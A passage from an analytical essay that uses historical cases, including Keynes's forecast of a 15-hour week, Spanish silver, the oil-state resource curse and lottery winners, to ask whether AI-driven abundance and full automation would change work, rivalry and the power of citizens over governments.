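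But a doubling every 224,000 years is slow by economic standards. People with modern brains lived as foragers for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed, so intelligence, though necessary for farming, can't have been the last ingredient to arrive. Farming began separately in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which suggests that a warmer and steadier climate was the trigger.

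Kremer's theory can explain the long wait, because a few million scattered people have few ideas and easily lose them. Roodman adds that ideas probably spread no faster than genes until language developed, which he places 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. AI need not repeat the delay, since it would start with language, libraries and factories already in place, but the first great increase in intelligence did take a very long time to change how people lived.

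### Whether the record can identify a cause

Farming changed the food supply and let people settle down, live closer together and accumulate property. The Industrial Revolution changed fuel, science, wages and trade within a few generations. With only two or three jumps and so many changes in each, no statistical method can separate the causes. More careful estimates of ancient populations would help show whether growth came in steps or along a curve, but not what drove it.

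Cases in which one suspected cause arrived without the other are more informative. Tasmania's loss of tools supports the ideas explanation, and fission's failure to speed up growth is evidence against the energy explanation. But the number of researchers worldwide has also multiplied since 1960 without growth accelerating, which is evidence against the ideas explanation. None of these cases fully isolates one cause, and together they are weaker evidence than the details of how particular technologies work. Hanson himself chooses AI because labor receives most of the income in a modern economy, a reason unrelated to growth modes.

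The record is stronger evidence that the pace of growth can change enormously than that it will change soon. A scholar in 1700 would have been badly wrong to expect either that the next three centuries would resemble the last three or that every acceleration would continue. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports economist Javier Birchenall's calculation that someone extending the trends of early farming from 200 BC would have predicted today's population for the year 1000.

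## Whether material plenty by itself changes a society

Economic output can jump without an equally large change in how people live and govern themselves. Vinge thought that without superhuman minds, society would never properly absorb sudden riches, while others have expected abundance alone to end the need to work and most of the reasons people fight. No society has yet had nearly free goods of every kind, so the closest evidence comes from countries that got rich slowly and from people and governments that got rich suddenly.

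### Keynes's forecast

The economist John Maynard Keynes made the best-known forecast of plenty in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that within a hundred years people in advanced countries would be four to eight times as well off, and that a 15-hour working week might be enough. He thought people would soon satisfy their absolute needs, meaning those they feel regardless of what others have, though their desire to be superior to others might have no limit. He still expected most people to turn to other things and to regard the love of money as something close to a mental illness.

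Keynes was right about income. British output per person in 2011 was a little over five times its 1931 level, according to *The 15-Hour Week* (Crafts, 2021). *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (Friedman, 2015) puts the United States on course for eight times by 2029. But British men's paid work fell only from about 48 hours a week to 35, averaged over the year, including holidays. The American working week fell from 47 hours in 1930 to 39 in 1970 and has hardly changed since.

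People took much of their extra free time in retirement. Crafts calculates that a 20-year-old British man in 2011 could expect 58% more waking hours outside paid work than a 20-year-old in 1931, and that more than two thirds of the increase would come after he retired. That is probably more than Keynes would have expected, because experts in the 1930s didn't foresee how much longer old people would live. Long retirements also help explain the long working weeks, since people have to save for retirement.

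Friedman argues that the American work week stopped shrinking because of inequality. The median family's income grew by 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973, but by only 0.3% a year from then until 2012, so most families never got as rich as the output figures suggest. The timing fits well, but inequality can't be the whole explanation. According to Our World in Data's *Are we working more than ever?* (2020), hours in Germany have kept falling, to less than half their nineteenth-century level, even though inequality has risen in nearly all rich countries. Crafts also finds that highly educated British men worked longer in 2014 than in 1974, although they tend to be well paid. Higher pay makes people richer, but it also means they give up more income for each hour they take off.

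Lottery prizes separate these two effects, because winners get richer while their hourly pay stays the same. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google DeepMind researchers, reports that 85% to 89% of winners in American and Swedish studies kept working. The average prize in one American study was $7.2 million. Many Swedish winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave or reduced their hours. Wealth alone doesn't seem to make most people quit working, at least while the people around them still have jobs.

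Keynes also expected the change to come gradually. Incomes that grow four- to eightfold in a century rise by only 1.4% to 2.1% a year. British life did change a great deal over the period, though often not as he predicted. He worried that the wives of rich men had too little to do, but the share of married women with jobs rose from 10% in 1931 to 49% in 1971.

### Whether plenty would end rivalry

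Drexler expects atomically precise manufacturing to remove many of the reasons for conflict. In *Radical Abundance*, as quoted in *My Critique Of Drexler*, he writes that there can be "no vital interest in resources that are no longer scarce".

He makes the argument more carefully in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, which assumes that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to its owner. If two countries each hold half of the world's resources and the total grows a thousandfold, continuing to share equally would double each country's wealth almost ten times. A country that seized 90% of the new total would get about 10.8 doublings, and the extra 0.8 seems too small a gain to justify a war.

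But a country that seized 90% of *today's* resources would also gain about 0.8 doublings. Drexler concedes in a footnote that the formula treats the two gains as equal. He replies that most people would care much more about doubling their present income than about doubling a huge fortune they don't have yet. This psychological claim is plausible, but the formula doesn't support it.

The formula does support the narrower conclusion that the prospect of plenty discourages wars that would destroy it, but not wars that would only decide who gets the larger share. If the loser of a war would still keep 10% of the total, fighting for 90% is worthwhile whenever the chance of losing is below about 27%, however large the total is. If losing would instead destroy the new wealth and leave the country no richer than it is today, fighting is worthwhile only if the chance of losing is below about 8%.

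Hanson replies to Drexler that most economists long ago abandoned the idea that people will be satisfied once they have "enough". People with less energy, fewer materials or worse designs than others would still be poor by comparison, and would struggle to catch up. Drexler accepts that the desire for status weakens his argument, though he thinks high living standards for everyone would help. He worries more about people who want power over others.

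Some things also stay scarce no matter how productive factories become. *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists land, energy and human time. Cheap fusion might make energy abundant, but the center of Paris would still have room for only so many people, and people would still have limited time for each other.

Cheap goods can even make such things more expensive. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), a theoretical study of automation, finds that whether this happens depends on how much more people buy when prices fall. Suppose households spend $50 a week on manufactured goods and $50 on rent, and the goods become 90% cheaper. If people buy ten times as many goods, they still spend $50 on them and rents stay the same. If they buy only four times as many, they spend $20 on goods, which leaves $80 for the same number of houses, and rents rise by 60%. One reader of Hanson's post similarly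 complained that consumer goods have become cheap since 1970 while land and education have become much more expensive.

### Spanish silver

Spain is the classic case of sudden wealth. In the 1540s, Spaniards began mining the world's largest silver deposits, at Potosí in what is now Bolivia, and the Crown took a fifth of private miners' output. *Institutions and the Resource Curse in Early Modern Spain* (Drelichman and Voth, 2008) finds that silver provided 29% of the Crown's revenue at its peak in 1587–89. By comparison, oil and gas provided 24% of Norway's government revenue and 82% of Saudi Arabia's in the early 2000s.

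The silver's main political effect was to let Philip II borrow. He needed the consent of the Cortes, a parliament in which 18 cities had votes, to raise new taxes, but bankers from Genoa would lend to him without it because they expected the treasure fleets to keep arriving. He could start a war and ask the Cortes for money later, when refusing might mean defeat. After he stopped paying his debts in 1575, the Cortes agreed to double the sales tax but got no additional control over his spending. By 1598 his long-term debt was seven times his annual revenue, whereas Henry VIII of England never managed to borrow more than twice his.

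The economic gains didn't last. Charotti, Palma and Pereira dos Santos (2022), in *American treasure and the decline of Spain*, compare Spain with a weighted average of other European economies that had closely matched it before 1500. Spanish output per person was about 40% higher than this average by 1600, but 40% lower by 1750. Silver had pushed up Spanish prices, so industries such as cloth lost out to cheaper imports. Charotti and colleagues also blame growing royal power and lobbies that captured the state. They date the political decline later than Drelichman and Voth do, noting that parliaments in Spain and Portugal met as often as England's until the seventeenth century.

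Comparing Spain with other countries can't show what would have happened without any American silver, because those countries received it too, only later and through trade. So much else happened in 250 years that the silver was probably only one cause of Spain's decline. Even the boom was slow, since a gain of 40% over a century adds only about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. The treasure changed who held power in Spain but didn't produce anything like a singularity.

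### The oil states

Natural wealth can harm a country, an effect that economists and political scientists call the *resource curse*. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, concludes that oil tends to keep dictatorships in power, increase some kinds of corruption and help start civil wars in poor and middle-income countries. Between 1960 and 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico made a successful transition to democracy. The usual explanation is that a ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and pay his supporters well.

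The effect on economic growth is less clear. Drelichman and Voth reproduce data on 87 countries from 1965 to 1990, in which economies that relied more on exporting raw materials grew more slowly. But the pattern disappears among countries with good institutions. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) describes research by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who find that resource wealth goes with faster growth and better institutions.

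These results differ partly because researchers measure resource wealth differently. Ross notes that the United States produced more oil per person than Nigeria but used all of it at home, while Nigeria was too poor to use its own oil and exported it. A measure based on exports therefore makes poor countries look richer in resources than they are, and can lead researchers to attribute problems to oil that come from poverty.

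Researchers also disagree about the political effect. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo 2008) compares countries with their own past and finds no sign that dependence on oil and minerals undermines democracy. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross 2014) reanalyzes a later version of their data, which goes back to 1800, and concludes that Haber and Menaldo are right about the period before the 1970s. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic more than twice as often as oil producers. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to governments taking over their oil industries in the 1970s and collecting profits that foreign companies used to keep.

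If they are right, the damage comes from governments having their own source of money, since many of these countries had plenty of oil before 1980 too. The comparison is imperfect because oil prices also rose sharply in the 1970s, making profits much larger. Others suspect that bad government causes dependence on oil, rather than the reverse. Ross answers convincingly that companies avoid exploring for oil in badly governed countries, which should make oil look less harmful than it is.

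Oil wealth didn't end work for the citizens of the Gulf states, because their governments gave them jobs. In 2001, most of these governments employed over 60% of the national workforce, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. Chan and colleagues report that public employees in Arab countries are happier than private-sector employees, and attribute this to secure jobs, higher pay and lighter workloads. But depending on the government has risks. When oil prices fell in the 2010s, governments cut subsidies on necessities and often responded to public protest with more repression.

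### From one country's windfall to plenty everywhere

A windfall in one country lets its people buy what other people make. Spain bought its neighbors' cloth with its silver, and the Gulf states hire millions of foreign workers. A lottery winner can retire comfortably only because other people still work in shops and hospitals. If every country had received as much silver as Spain, prices would have risen everywhere and hardly anyone would have been richer.

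Oil makes a government rich because other countries don't have enough of it. If energy became nearly free everywhere, oil would lose most of its value, and governments that rely on it would lose most of that private income. Worldwide energy abundance might therefore weaken the resource curse instead of spreading it.

The oil states may be a better guide to a world in which a few companies or governments own the machines that make everything. According to *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, the owners of computing power would keep profiting from its scarcity only while demand exceeded supply. If chips stayed scarce while most goods became cheap, their owners would be in much the same position as a government with an oil field.

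### Governments that don't need their people

Binder argues that replacing human labor would change politics more than cheap goods would. He thinks governments have had to listen to their citizens partly because they have always needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Citizens would lose this influence if machines created the wealth and did the fighting. "Full automation could make every state a petrostate", he writes. The balance of power between countries would change too, because a small population could support a huge army of machines. If industrial output doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival.

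Spain's history supports Binder. Silver never provided more than a third of the Crown's revenue, but that was enough to weaken the Cortes. The loss of the Armada in 1588 then cost the king a full year's revenue, and he had to ask the Cortes for new taxes. This time the Cortes attached conditions, at least on paper.

Full automation would reduce a ruler's dependence on people more than silver or oil does. Even the richest oil state needs people to run its hospitals, police and army. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, a risk that a ruler with obedient machines would not face.

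But an automated government would still need money, and the owners of the machines would have to provide it. If a few companies owned nearly all the machines, those companies would gain the influence that ordinary taxpayers had lost. If most citizens owned a share, the government would still depend on their taxes, though no longer on their work.

The evidence from oil also suggests that the danger of automation could depend heavily on a country's form of government when automation arrives. Ross finds strong evidence that oil helps dictatorships survive but mixed evidence on whether it weakens democracies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one.

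Binder thinks people can avoid the bad outcome because machines that build drones can also build enough houses and hospitals to make everyone rich within a decade or so of full automation.

### Whether people would be better off without work

Retirees provide some evidence that shared abundance could free people. More than 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives, according to Chan and colleagues. But the 20% to 30% who feel they were forced out of work do worse. A study of factory closures in Denmark also found that workers were 79% more likely to die in the year they lost their jobs, despite the country's generous welfare system.

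Much of the harm of unemployment seems to come from breaking the social rule that people should work. When unemployed Germans reached retirement age, they became more satisfied with their lives, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A British study found that unemployment hurts people less when their partners or many people in their region are also out of work. If nobody had to work, people might therefore be much happier than the unemployed are today. The change would be hardest on people who lost their jobs while most others still had theirs.

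It also matters whether people can rely on their income. Chan and colleagues describe research showing that women with their own earnings can more easily leave unhappy marriages but are no more likely to divorce if their marriages are happy. Owning a share of the machines could give people similar independence from employers and officials. A government payment would be less secure, as citizens of the Gulf states found when they lost their subsidies.

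These effects don't require goods to be cheap. A country could have free energy and factories that can make almost anything, but still need people to run the factories, teach the children and guard the borders. Its people would live very well, though they might pay more for a house in a good location. They could still go on strike, and the government couldn't ignore them for long.

In a country where machines did all the work but scarce materials kept goods as expensive as they are today, people would be no richer on average, yet most would have lost their wages and the power to strike. Politics would probably change far more there than in the country with free goods. Self-copying factories that needed no staff would both make goods cheap and make workers unnecessary, whether or not the software running them was called AI.
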